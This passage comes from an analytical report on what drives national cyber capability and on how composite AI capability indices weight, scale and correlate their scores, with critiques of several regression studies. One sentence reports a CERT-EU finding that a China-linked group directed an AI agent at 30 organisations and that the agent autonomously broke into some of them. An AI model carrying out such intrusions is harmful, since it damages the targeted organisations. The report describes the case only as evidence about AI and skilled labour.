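The coefficients for programming skill and rivals are statistically significant in every version of the model that includes them. The coefficient for GDP per head is never significant, but GDP per head could still have an effect. Its largest coefficient, 0.329, has a standard error of 0.264, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on the odds runs from a 17 percent reduction to more than a doubling.

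Craig thinks higher income probably helps a country acquire technical skills, which make a cyber unit more likely. If so, holding skills constant hides part of the effect of income. The models also leave out total GDP. They include a marker for seven major powers, but it is not statistically significant. Two versions replace programming skill with the number of computer science articles, which large countries can produce more easily.

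Craig measures programming skill by results at the international school olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Every country sends a small team, so a poor state can do well by training a few talented pupils intensively. North Korea came fourth in the mathematics olympiad in both 2015 and 2019.

Military organisation also seems to matter. *How Does Military Professionalization Affect Cyber Capacity Development?* finds that states with more professional armed forces are more likely to give them cyber duties, which fits Horowitz's emphasis on organisation. But both studies explain only which states set up cyber units, and if Smeets is right, many of those units can do little.

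### What the operations achieved

North Korea made money from its cyber operations, Iran disrupted its targets and gained publicity, and Israel gathered intelligence and somewhat delayed an enemy's weapons programme. It is less clear whether any of them became more powerful overall.

Stolen cryptocurrency helps North Korea pay for missiles and nuclear weapons despite sanctions. An analyst quoted by Lee thinks this money, together with closer ties to Russia and China, gives Kim Jong Un less reason to compromise on his nuclear programme. That is a gain in power if power means the ability to resist other states. But the central bank attributes the North's recent growth to trade and cooperation with Russia and China and to state projects, and the country is still one of the poorest in Asia.

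Iran's cyber forces did not deter Israel and the United States from bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025. One of the sites was Natanz, which Stuxnet had attacked about fifteen years earlier. Neither Iran's ability to retaliate online nor Israel's ability to sabotage machines remotely had settled the dispute, and the stronger air forces did most of the damage.

### Whether AI lowers the cost of entry

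AI could matter a great deal if a shortage of skilled people is the main obstacle, as Smeets argues, because it can do part of their work. *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, by CERT-EU, the cyber security service for EU institutions, describes a group with reported links to China that directed an AI agent at 30 organisations. The agent broke into a small number of them autonomously. This is good evidence that AI can replace some skilled labour, but China already had many hackers, so the case doesn't show AI giving a state a cyber capability it previously lacked.

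Evidence about poorer states is thinner. TRM Labs wrote in April 2026 that its analysts had "begun to speculate" about North Korean use of AI tools. The rise in the amount stolen is weak evidence of such use, because without the Binance theft the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, half the 2025 figure. A single theft that large could reflect AI, long preparation or one employee's mistake.

The number of recorded operations hasn't jumped either. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues report 14 percent fewer operations in the second quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, and 9 percent fewer than the long-term average. Familiar states still led the list. Since quiet intrusions often take a year to come to light, these figures can't rule out a recent change.

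Cheaper attacks could also hurt small states more than they help them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as worried about their security as AI models improve, and developers restrict access to some of the models most useful for defence. The poor states most likely to gain are those that already have good operators, who can choose targets and check an AI agent's work. On that reasoning, AI would help North Korea sooner than it would help a country of similar income that has never trained hackers.

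## What AI capability rankings measure

Rankings of countries' AI capability mostly come from composite indices, which combine many indicators into a single score. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine of them. The four below are the most relevant to national capability, but they cover different countries and don't all rate the same thing.

| Index | What it rates | Countries | Indicators | Top three |
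|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Amount of AI activity in a country | 36 | 42 | United States, China, India |
| Tortoise's Global AI Index | AI implementation, innovation and investment | 83 | 122 | United States, China, Singapore |
| Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index | How far a government can use AI to benefit the public | 195 | 69 | United States, France, United Kingdom |
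| The IMF's AI Preparedness Index | Readiness to adopt AI | 174 | 29 | Singapore, Denmark, United States |

The counts for every index except Oxford's come from *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), which sets out Stanford's method. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extends the data to 2024 and uses fewer indicators. Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026 (*AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

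The index from Tortoise, a British news company, has seven categories. The United States leads in talent, infrastructure and commercial activity, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, used to rate how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Its latest edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), also covers AI in the wider economy and protection against AI's harms. The IMF's scores are for 2023.

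### Scaling, weighting and adding

Stanford publishes its formulas and weights, so its index is the easiest to take apart. Fattorini and colleagues first scale each indicator from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest, with the same formula as the Belfer Center's cyber index. They then average the indicators within each of eight groups, called pillars, and average the pillars:

pillar score = Σ (indicator weight × scaled indicator)/Σ (indicator weights)

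country score = Σ (pillar weight × pillar score)/Σ (pillar weights)

The notable AI models indicator, for example, has 9 of the 70 weight points in the research pillar, which has 10 of the 35 points shared among all pillars. It therefore makes up 9/70 × 10/35, or 3.7 percent, of the final score. The table gives this share for several indicators in the 2024 release.

| Indicator | Share of final score |
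|---|---|
| Performance of the country's supercomputers | 4.6% |
| Existence of a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Number of notable AI models | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6% |
| Gender balance among AI workers on LinkedIn | 2.9% |
| Mood of social media posts about AI | 2.2% |

A country could gain 4.4 points by publishing a strategy, more than it could gain by producing more notable models than any other country. Those 4.4 points are nearly half of the nine that separated Britain, in third place for 2023, from Singapore in tenth.

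Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights, and the index uses the median. They considered education important but gave it a low weight because the available data favour countries that teach in English. Basing the weights partly on data quality is a sensible precaution, but it makes the final score harder to interpret.

Scaling also makes every score relative, so a country's score can fall even when its AI industry is growing. Private AI investment in China rose from $7.8 billion in 2023 to $9.3 billion in 2024, but in the United States it rose from $67.2 billion to $109.1 billion. If the country with the least investment had almost none, China's scaled score for investment would have fallen from about 12 to 9.

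When a country has no figure for an indicator, Stanford fills in the median of the other countries, which raises the scores of weak countries and lowers those of strong ones. LinkedIn data make up about a tenth of the total weight, and the indicators carrying most of that tenth had no data for 31 percent of the countries in 2023. Six countries, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, fell short of Stanford's usual standard for data coverage, but Stanford kept them in because of their strategic importance.

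Revisions to a ranking can change a country's place as much as real events do. The 2024 release ranked Britain third and India fourth for 2023. The 2025 release, as reported in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, ranked them sixth and seventh for the same year. The article describes India's rise to third in 2024 as a sharp jump, but India rose only one place from its rank in the older release.

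### How weights change the order

A hypothetical index covers three countries. P builds advanced AI but has patchy internet access, Q is well connected and well governed but builds little AI, and R does fairly well in all three areas.

| | Chips and models | Internet access | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Q | 20 | 100 | 90 |
| R | 55 | 70 | 60 |

The same nine numbers can produce four different rankings:

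| Method | P | Q | R | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 63 | 70 | 62 | Q, P, R |
| 60% for chips and models, 20% for each of the others | 78 | 50 | 59 | P, R, Q |
| 60% for internet access, 20% for each of the others | 54 | 82 | 65 | Q, R, P |
| Multiply the three scores and take the cube root | 58 | 56 | 61 | R, P, Q |

Each country comes first under at least one method. The last row changes only how the scores are combined, not the weights. Adding the scores lets Q's good policy make up for its lack of chips, while multiplying them makes a very low score reduce the total much more. Multiplying is probably more realistic for building advanced models, because a country that lacks chips can't replace them with legislation. The order of two countries stays the same under any weights only if one scores at least as well as the other on every indicator.

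The weights matter in real indices too. Iida and colleagues publish scores for all six pillars of the Oxford index: policy capacity, infrastructure, governance, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The pillars evidently don't count equally, since a plain average would give Estonia 75.1 and its official score is 69.6. Recalculating the ranking with other weights moves China a long way:

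| Weights | China's rank |
|---|---|
| Official | 8 |
| All six pillars equal | 12 |
| Equal, leaving out public sector adoption | 3 |
| Only infrastructure and development and diffusion, equally | 2 |

The United States ranks first in all four versions. It leads by so much in infrastructure and in development and diffusion that only unusual weights would move it out of first place, so the top rank is much more reliable than the eighth.

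### How far the indices agree

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues compared five measures across about 149 countries: the 2023 Oxford index, the IMF index, a score they built from Stanford data, the United Nations' index of digital government, and broadband subscriptions per hundred people. Their Stanford score averages private investment, share of AI publications, availability of AI skills and number of AI policies, so it is not the Vibrancy Tool itself. They report three statistics of agreement:

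- **Cronbach's alpha, 0.93.** Alpha indicates how consistently a set of measures rises and falls together, with 1 as the maximum.
- **First principal component, about 76 percent of the variance.** This is the share of all the differences in the data that a single underlying score could capture.
- **Kendall's W, about 0.81.** W compares several rankings at once, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

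Alpha, the first component's share of the variance, and W all describe much the same correlations. Alpha equals kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of measures and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. With five measures, an alpha of 0.93 implies an average correlation of about 0.73. If every pair had that correlation, the first component would account for 78 percent of the variance, close to the reported figure. A W of 0.81 implies an average rank correlation of about 0.76. Alpha also rises with the number of measures, so ten measures with an average correlation of only 0.5 would still have an alpha of 0.91.

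The five measures agree, probably because they all reflect general digital development (good networks, educated people and competent administration) rather than AI specifically. Two of them, broadband and digital government, don't measure AI at all. The Oxford index correlates slightly better with the digital government index (0.89) than with the IMF's index of AI preparedness (0.86).

The 2024 Oxford index and the UN's digital government score also share some inputs. The UN's telecommunications index is one of the three parts of the digital government score, and *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California, Los Angeles website, lists it among the inputs to the Oxford index. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and treat the close match between readiness and digital government as descriptive rather than explanatory.

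As with the cyber rankings, very large differences between countries also make it easier for rankings to agree. The Netherlands scored about 75 in the 2023 Oxford index and Syria about 18. Agreement on thousands of such pairs raises all three statistics but does not help decide whether China is ahead of France.

### Where they disagree

The table lists the top ten countries in Stanford's ranking for 2023, with their places in the latest Oxford index and their order by nominal GDP in 2023.

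| | Stanford rank | Oxford rank | GDP rank among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| India | 4 | 27 | 5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 19 | 9 |
| France | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| South Korea | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Germany | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Japan | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Singapore | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The rank correlation between the two indices is 0.22 for these ten countries. The Stanford ranking has a correlation of about 0.5 with GDP, and the Oxford ranking about 0.2. Ten countries are too few for precise estimates, the indices are two years apart, and selecting the leaders of one index tends to lower its correlation with any other. But a researcher using only the Stanford index would be more likely than one using only the Oxford index to conclude that AI capability follows economic size among the leading countries.

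China accounts for much of the disagreement. In the 2023 Oxford index, it scored about 70 and ranked around the top fifteen. According to Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues, its strong results for research and data could not offset modest ones for open government and AI ethics. China ranked 23rd in 2024 and eighth in 2025, when Oxford Insights also changed the index's question and method. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported China sixth and South Korea eighth for 2025, but Oxford Insights then found errors and published corrected rankings in January 2026, with South Korea fifth and China eighth.

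Chinese AI can't have improved and declined as quickly as these ranks suggest, and the swings are partly due to missing data. The *Government AI Readiness Index* (2019) ranked China 20th and attributed this largely to gaps in the data, although Chinese governments were already using AI in public services. In the latest edition, China comes second to the United States in infrastructure and in development and diffusion, but scores only 49 for public sector adoption, against 93 for the United States. Iida and colleagues explain that outsiders can see little of what the Chinese government deploys, and they expect that complete information would place China higher. A low rank for China is therefore weak evidence that a large economy has underperformed in AI.

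India ranks highly when an index counts totals. Fattorini and colleagues found that in 2023 India ranked first in citations of AI conference papers, third in AI journal papers and second in AI projects on the software site GitHub. It also ranked second in the number of social media posts about AI, which probably reflects its population of 1.4 billion more than its technical ability. If India and Singapore published the same number of papers, Singapore would have about 240 times as many per head.

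Small, rich countries do much better in Stanford's per-head ranking. Luxembourg came first for 2023 with 46.8 points, followed by Singapore with 43.7 and the United States with 27.3. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, so one newly funded AI company there counts as much per head as about 500 in the United States.

Stanford's ranking by totals also includes several rates, such as the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills. In its separate score for economic competitiveness, Luxembourg comes third with 26.3, just behind China's 27.1. China attracted far more investment, but Luxembourg did well on hiring, concentration of talent and net migration of AI workers.

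### When wealth is part of the score

Like the Economist Intelligence Unit's cyber ranking, AI capability rankings include many indicators that result from wealth or good government, such as internet speed, schooling, investment and regulation. A ranking built this way will correlate with GDP per head even if AI capability does not, a problem known as circularity.

The effect can be large. Suppose AI capability had no relation to income at all, and an index gave half its weight to capability and half to indicators that simply reflect income. With both halves on the same scale, the index would have a correlation with income of

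0.5/√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71.

A correlation between national income and an AI capability ranking is weak evidence that capability follows wealth if the ranking includes income-related indicators. Suppose those indicators had 30 percent of the weight and tracked income exactly, while the other indicators, taken together, varied just as much but were unrelated to income. The ranking's scores would still have a correlation of about 0.39 with income.

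Of the four indices, the IMF's probably overlaps most with measures of economic and state power, because it mainly measures general conditions for adopting AI, such as digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. It includes the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness, which is also a common measure of state capacity. Testing whether state capacity predicts the IMF score therefore partly compares the rating with itself. Tortoise's index also includes general indicators, such as total public spending on research and development. Stanford mostly chose indicators specific to AI, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because internet speed and private investment still depend on income.

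Indicators such as internet access still belong in an index of AI readiness, because a country with poor access will find it hard to use AI widely. But readiness defined this way is nearly the same as being rich and well governed, so its correlation with wealth can't show that wealth produces AI capability.

Scores for policy can weaken an index's correlation with GDP, as they do in the ITU's cybersecurity index. In the latest Oxford index, Serbia and Egypt both score 100 for policy capacity, while the United States scores 92.5. Nigeria scores 80.5, about twice Switzerland's 39, but for development and diffusion Switzerland scores 61 and Nigeria 39. Giving points for policy documents lets some poorer countries rank above others that have much more AI, which can look like evidence that AI is changing which states are powerful. Circularity has the opposite effect on the correlation, so the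 net effect depends on the index's weights.

### Which indicators come closest to capability

Tests of a country's models are the most direct evidence of whether it can build advanced AI. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' anonymous answers, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the top American model at 1,503 points and the top Chinese one at 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, this 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The gap is much larger in Stanford's composite index for 2024, where the United States has 78.6 points and China 37.0. But Arena measures how well people like a model's answers, not how many people a country can serve with it or how well the model can run a long project.

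Counts of leading models are less direct, since they depend on which models researchers consider notable and give major and minor advances equal weight. Investment is even less direct, because money can be wasted. Papers and patents show research activity but can be poor guides to what a country can build. In 2023, Fattorini and colleagues counted 61 notable models from the United States and 15 from China, but China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States.

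These differences also limit how well a composite score can measure concentration. In 2023, the United States had almost nine times China's private AI investment and four times as many notable models, but only about a third as many AI patents. Stanford's overall scores were 70.1 for the United States and 40.2 for China, a ratio of 1.7. That ratio combines very different gaps, and zero on the scale means the lowest country in the sample, not an absence of AI. It therefore can't be used to estimate how much more AI the United States has than China, and an elasticity calculated from such scores would not show whether AI is more concentrated than GDP.

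AI compute would better indicate a country's ability to train and run models at large scale, but the indices measure it poorly. Stanford relies on the Top500, a list of supercomputers that owners submit voluntarily, and many of the largest private AI clusters are not on it. Fattorini and colleagues gave infrastructure a lower weight partly because they had no figures on data centres.

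## Statistical studies of what predicts a country's AI score

Most statistical studies of why countries differ in AI take a composite index as the outcome, usually the IMF's or Oxford's. They therefore explain how ready a country is to use AI, not how many chips or advanced models it has. They could still show whether readiness depends more on economic size, income per head, state capacity or talent, but several use predictors that overlap heavily with the index.

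### Conditions in 1960

One way to avoid that overlap is to use predictors from long before AI mattered. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank working paper, tests whether 67 historical, political and economic characteristics of countries predict their scores on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index for 2023. The characteristics come from a data set that the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin and colleagues built to study economic growth. Many describe countries around 1960, so AI can't have caused them.

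With 67 candidates, there are 2⁶⁷ possible regression models, or about 150 billion billion. A researcher who reported just one could easily pick a model that supports a favourite theory. Mandon instead uses Bayesian model averaging, which gives each model M a probability:

P(M | data) ∝ P(data | M) × P(M).

The last term is the model's probability before anyone looks at the data. The other term on the right is larger for models that fit well with few variables. A variable's inclusion probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the models that contain it. Suppose the only candidates were life expectancy and income, and the probabilities were 0.60 for the model with life expectancy alone, 0.05 for income alone, 0.30 for both and 0.05 for neither. Life expectancy's inclusion probability would then be 0.90 and income's 0.35. With 67 candidates, there are too many possible models to fit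 them all, so Mandon's program took 30 million steps through the more probable ones.

| Characteristic | Inclusion probability | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy in 1960 | 0.998 | Positive |
| Years open to trade | 0.946 | Positive |
| Revolutions and military coups | 0.690 | Negative |
| Confucian share of the population | 0.403 | Positive |
| Economic size in 1960 | 0.360 | Positive |
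| Enrolment in higher education in 1960 | 0.188 | Positive |
| Population in 1960 | 0.076 | Positive |
| Income per head in 1960 | 0.005 | Unclear |

Mandon lists life expectancy, higher education and economic size as early conditions associated with AI preparedness today, but the evidence is strong only for life expectancy. Higher education and economic size have inclusion probabilities below one half, so they probably don't belong in the model. Twenty more years of life expectancy in 1960 go with a score about 0.14 higher on the index's scale from 0 to 1, which is the difference between Malaysia and the United States. In the models that include economic size, an economy ten times as large goes with a score only about 0.04 higher.

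Being rich in 1960 may still have helped, despite the tiny probability for income per head. People in richer countries lived longer, so life expectancy already contains much of the information in income. When two predictors are this similar, model averaging tends to favour whichever fits slightly better, and the other then adds little. Life expectancy may also reflect how well a government ran clinics and water supplies, so it could partly stand for state capacity.

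Mandon warns that one of the four parts of the IMF index rewards openness to trade, so a country that opened early and stayed open gets points directly for its openness.

### Countries above the line

Mandon's second analysis asks which countries score better than their economies predict. He measures an economy by its complexity, meaning how varied and sophisticated its exports and research papers are, rather than by its size or income. Separate indices for exports and research go into one complexity score from 0 to 1, and he fits the line

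AI preparedness = α + β × complexity,

giving each country a weight in proportion to its population. Across 125 economies, complexity accounts for 70 percent of the variation in AI preparedness, or 79 percent if all countries count equally.

The predicted scores in his appendix imply that α is about 0.294 and β about 0.509. Singapore has a complexity of 0.718, so its predicted score is 0.294 + 0.509 × 0.718 = 0.66. Its actual score is 0.80, which gives a residual of 0.14.

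To count as an overperformer, a country must have a positive residual and also reach a minimum score, which depends on its income group.

| Income group | Minimum score | Overperformers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.7 | Australia, Denmark, Finland, Hong Kong, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea |
| Upper-middle | 0.5 | Albania, China, Costa Rica, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Ukraine |
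| Lower-middle and low | 0.4 | Ghana, India, Morocco, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam |

A column in the appendix wrongly marks China, India and Malaysia as ordinary performers and Brazil as an overperformer, but the scores beside it support the list above.

The minimum scores exclude some of the countries furthest above the line. The United Arab Emirates exceeds its predicted score by 0.13 and Lithuania by 0.12, but both score below 0.7. Japan qualifies with a residual of only 0.01. The method also makes it almost impossible for the United States to qualify. The country has the highest complexity, so its predicted score is 0.803, slightly above the highest actual score in the sample. Its actual score of 0.771 is slightly below that prediction.

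Mandon also fits separate lines for different income groups, and the choice of line changes the results for poorer countries. Ghana scores 0.425. The line for 43 low- and lower-middle-income economies predicts 0.394, so Ghana counts as an overperformer, but the line for all 125 economies predicts 0.424, almost exactly its actual score. The same switch reduces Rwanda's residual from 0.05 to 0.02, but China's is about 0.1 on either line.

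He reports that the overperformers' scores are significantly higher than predicted. This is weak evidence that they have done anything special, because he chose them for scoring higher than predicted. A group chosen that way would have a positive average residual even if all the residuals were random noise.

Mandon's later summary for the World Bank, *AI readiness is a policy choice*, describes the gaps between actual and predicted scores as "the fingerprints of deliberate policy choices". But the gaps reflect everything that the equation leaves out, including income. On the line for all 125 economies, high-income economies score 0.02 above their predictions on average, and low-income ones 0.07 below. Countries that export oil or gas can have high incomes and low complexity, which probably helps explain the large gaps for Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Income may therefore account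 for some of what Mandon attributes to policy.

The same summary calls regulation and ethics the top driver of overperformance in every income group. Mandon's own figures don't support this for the upper-middle-income group, where digital infrastructure makes up 28.8 percent of the overperformers' scores and regulation 24.5 percent. These shares also don't show what drives overperformance, because a part of the index could make up a large share of every country's score. Comparing the score on each part with the score that complexity predicts would be more useful.

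### AI readiness and digital government

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues use AI readiness as a predictor instead of an outcome. The outcome is the United Nations' index of digital government, which rates online services, telecommunications and education. Within world regions, countries that score 10 points higher on the 2023 Oxford index (out of 100) score 0.06 to 0.08 higher on digital government (out of 1). The relationship remains after they control for GDP per head and population.

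They conclude that readiness isn't merely a proxy for wealth. That may be true, but the test is poor. The Oxford index and the digital government index share inputs, so the two scores will still rise and fall together after a researcher removes the effect of income from both.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also report 0.82 as both the standardised coefficient and the share of variance explained. These can't both be right, because with a single predictor the share of variance explained is the square of the standardised coefficient. If the coefficient is correct, readiness explains 67 percent of the variance rather than 82 percent.

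Their panel study removes permanent differences between countries by comparing each country with itself. The equation is

digital government in year t = country effect + year effect + β × readiness in year t − 1.

The country effect controls for anything about a country that stayed the same from 2019 to 2023, such as geography or a long tradition of competent administration. The estimate of β is close to zero, based on about 495 observations on 177 countries.

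This null result is weaker than it looks, partly because the UN updates its index only every two years and the researchers filled each gap with the previous year's value. As a result, about half of the yearly changes in the outcome are automatically zero. The Oxford index also changed its method during the period. *Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli, 2020) reports that the index went from four dimensions to ten and tripled its number of indicators. The next edition had 42 indicators, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and *Government AI Readiness 2022* (2023) had 39. The year effects remove method changes that shifted every country's score equally, but not those that helped some countries more than others.

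A second test compares changes in digital government in countries that adopted their first national AI strategy with changes in countries that had no strategy, for up to three years before and after adoption. The effects were again small and uncertain. The test measures digital government, so it doesn't show whether strategies improve AI capability.

Spivakovskyy, Kesoyan and colleagues (2026), in *E-government development*, use a similar design and find that a country's digital government score rises with its readiness. They follow 170 countries but use only 2020, 2022 and 2024, when both indices had new data. The coefficient is 0.17 (p < 0.001) after they transform both variables to make their distributions more regular.

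This study avoids the filled-in years, which is an improvement, but it compares the two scores in the same year, when a shared input would move both. If both indices count telecommunications, for example, better telecommunications would raise both scores even if AI had no effect on government. The study therefore probably counts some of the overlap between the indices as an effect of AI, whereas the study by Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues probably misses some real change.

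Spivakovskyy and colleagues also conclude that recent reforms matter more than inherited advantages, because a country's average level of readiness adds nothing significant once the model includes changes over time. But in the usual version of this model, the coefficient on the average measures the gap between the effect of differences across countries and the effect of changes within them. An insignificant coefficient then means only that the study found no significant difference between the two effects, not that inherited advantages are unimportant.

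### Does readiness track GDP only loosely?

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues write that AI readiness "only loosely tracks traditional power metrics like GDP or military strength". As examples, they cite China, which ranks below several smaller economies, and Estonia and Uruguay, which do well in digital government. They don't report a correlation between AI readiness and either total GDP or military strength.

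Their ten highest-scoring countries do seem to fit the remark. Among them, the rank correlation between 2023 Oxford score and nominal GDP is almost zero, because Singapore and Finland score far above Germany and Japan. As with the cyber rankings, though, the top countries alone are a poor test.

A rough check with a wider range of countries gives a different result. The sample is every fifth economy in Mandon's alphabetical table, chosen without regard to score. This gives 25 economies, from Armenia to Zimbabwe. The table below compares their IMF scores with World Bank figures for 2023 GDP.

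| | Rank correlation with IMF score | With the other measure held constant |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| GDP per head | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Readiness therefore tracks economic size moderately well and income per head closely. Because the sample has only 25 countries, the true correlation with GDP could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The correlation with GDP after controlling for income per head, 0.38, is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Iraq and the Democratic Republic of Congo score far lower than expected for the size of their economies, while Moldova and Armenia score far higher.

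These results are little evidence of a country's ability to build AI, because the IMF index gives credit for networks and laws, which a small country can have as easily as a large one. The World Bank argues that a large home market is a significant advantage in AI because a company can serve extra users at almost no cost. A preparedness index would largely not measure that advantage.

### Predictors that are parts of the score

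*Policy, Governance, and Technology*, a preprint covering 155 countries from 2020 to 2024, finds that AI readiness is most closely related to innovation capacity, infrastructure, human capital and data availability. Vision, governance and ethics, and adaptability have smaller positive effects. All seven share their names with dimensions of the Oxford index. *Government AI Readiness 2022* lists vision, governance and ethics, digital capacity and adaptability under government, and HolonIQ's *Distribution of Government AI Readiness Index Scores by Dimensions* (2023) lists maturity, innovation capacity and human capital under the technology sector. The index's remaining three dimensions concern data and infrastructure.

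If the preprint uses the Oxford index as its outcome, as the names suggest, it is predicting a total from its parts, and its results largely reproduce the index's formula. If the three groups have equal weight, as do the dimensions within each group, then each of the four government dimensions makes up 8.3 percent of the total score (1/3 × 1/4), and each of the other six makes up 11.1 percent (1/3 × 1/3). The four "strongest predictors" are all among those six, and the three weaker ones are all government dimensions. A regression could therefore produce this pattern regardless of what makes countries good at AI.

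Gürsoy (2025) has the same problem, though he uses a different method, which looks for combinations of conditions that always accompany an outcome. Across 174 countries, he finds that high levels of all the variables behind a readiness score are necessary and sufficient for high readiness. This is close to true by definition, because the score is the sum of those variables.

The Latin American study has a less obvious version of the problem. Chang's *Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mature on Its Own* predicts the scores of 17 countries on a regional AI index from four other indices: innovation, the Oxford AI index, digital infrastructure and digital government. Together they explain 95.0 percent of the variance.

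But the Oxford index alone has a correlation of 0.974 with the regional index, so it explains 0.974², or 94.9 percent, of the variation. The other three indices add about a tenth of a percentage point. The study therefore mainly shows that two AI readiness indices agree about Latin America. Chang acknowledges that the regional index shares some indicators with the predictors, but argues that the correlations are too strong for overlap to be the only cause. Overlap would itself produce strong correlations, so their strength can't rule it out as the only cause.

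### Culture and type of government

*The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2024 Oxford scores of 61 countries with six cultural scores that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed, originally from surveys of IBM employees. Readiness is higher in countries that score high on individualism (a correlation of 0.55) and long-term orientation (0.47). It is lower where people accept large inequalities of power (−0.38) or dislike uncertainty (−0.31). Together, the six cultural scores explain 55 percent of the variance in readiness, but only individualism and long-term orientation remain significant when all six are included.

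These predictors are not parts of the outcome, which is an advantage over the preprint and the Latin American study. However, the equation does not control for income, and people in rich countries tend to score higher on individualism. If the correlation between individualism and income per head were 0.65, and that between income and readiness were 0.84, these two links alone would produce a correlation of 0.65 × 0.84 = 0.55 between individualism and readiness, which equals the reported figure. QUT's *The hidden driver of AI success* reports that, across 33 countries, culture predicts AI readiness much better than the ambition of a government's AI strategy does. This may reflect the weakness of strategies as a predictor more than the strength of culture, because almost any government can publish an ambitious document.

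Evidence on type of government is thinner. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) uses surveys from 47 countries and finds that people in more democratic countries tend to view AI less favourably. But the study measures attitudes, and a country with a sceptical public can still have excellent AI companies. In Mandon's analysis, political rights have an inclusion probability of only 0.006, so there is no sign in his data that democracy predicts preparedness once other characteristics are in the model.

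### Separating size, income, state capacity and talent

When predictors move together, a regression has trouble dividing the credit among them, a problem known as collinearity. It can be measured by how much it increases the variance of a coefficient's estimate:

variance inflation = 1/(1 − R²),

where R² is how well the other predictors explain this one. In Chang's study, the correlations among the four indices imply that the other three explain about 94 percent of the differences in innovation. The inflation factor is about 18, so the standard error is more than four times what it would be with unrelated predictors. With 17 countries, the study had almost no chance of finding a separate effect of innovation.

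The problem is less severe for the predictors that matter most here. Hanson and Sigman's state capacity scores share about 62 percent of their variance with income per head, which gives a variance inflation factor of 2.6. In an equation with only these two predictors, 170 countries would provide about as much information on each as 64 countries would if the predictors were unrelated. That is probably enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. Economic size and income per head are easier to separate because there are large poor countries and small rich ones. The two measures have a rank correlation of 0.53 in the sample of 25.

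The effect of talent is harder to isolate, because skilled people move to countries that already have well-paid AI jobs, so the number of AI researchers in a country is partly a result of its AI capability. Wealth also helps to produce talent by paying for universities, so a model that holds talent constant hides some of the effect of income, as Craig's model of cyber units did by holding programming skill constant. Socol and Iuga, in *Addressing brain drain and strengthening governance for advancing government readiness*, at least include the emigration of skilled people, the quality of governance and GDP per head in one model, for European Union members from 2018 to 2022. But EU countries are fairly similar, and five years is a short time for any of these factors to change.

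Adding more countries would not fix the measurement problem. Statistical agencies measure income more accurately than experts rate governments, so a regression that includes both tends to attribute some of the effect of government quality to income. The Oxford index, like the IMF's, also partly measures state capacity itself, since *Data Critique* lists the World Bank's governance indicators among its inputs.

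The choice of index also matters, because a predictor that works for one ranking may fail for another. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, finds average correlations of 0.33 to 0.47 among major rankings of AI readiness and governance. The comparison in Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues, which included two general measures of digital development, implies a much higher average of about 0.73.

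A better test would use an outcome that contains none of the predictors, such as computing power or the number of advanced models. It could then estimate

log(capability) = a + b₁ log(GDP) + b₂ log(GDP per head) + b₃ (state capacity) + b₄ (talent).

If capability simply follows economic size, b₁ should be about 1 and the other coefficients about zero. If capability is more concentrated than economic size among countries with similar incomes, b₁ should be well above 1. If capability follows Beckley's measure of power, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, b₁ and b₂ should be equal. The regressions on readiness scores can't test these predictions, because a score from 0 to 1 doesn't show how many times more capability one country has than another.

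The predictors should date from before the recent growth of AI, and the measure of talent should not depend on where AI companies are. School test results from around 2010 are one possible measure. The researcher should also estimate the equation on some countries and check its predictions for the rest, since a model can fit its own sample well by chance.

Two obstacles would remain. First, most countries have produced no advanced models, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researcher would need a method designed for counts with many zeros. Leaving those countries out would repeat the mistake of studying only successes. Second, there are very few leading countries. If the United States and China produce most of the advanced models, the estimates will depend heavily on those two, which differ in income, political system, language and access to chips all at once.

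## Where the world's AI computing power is and who controls it

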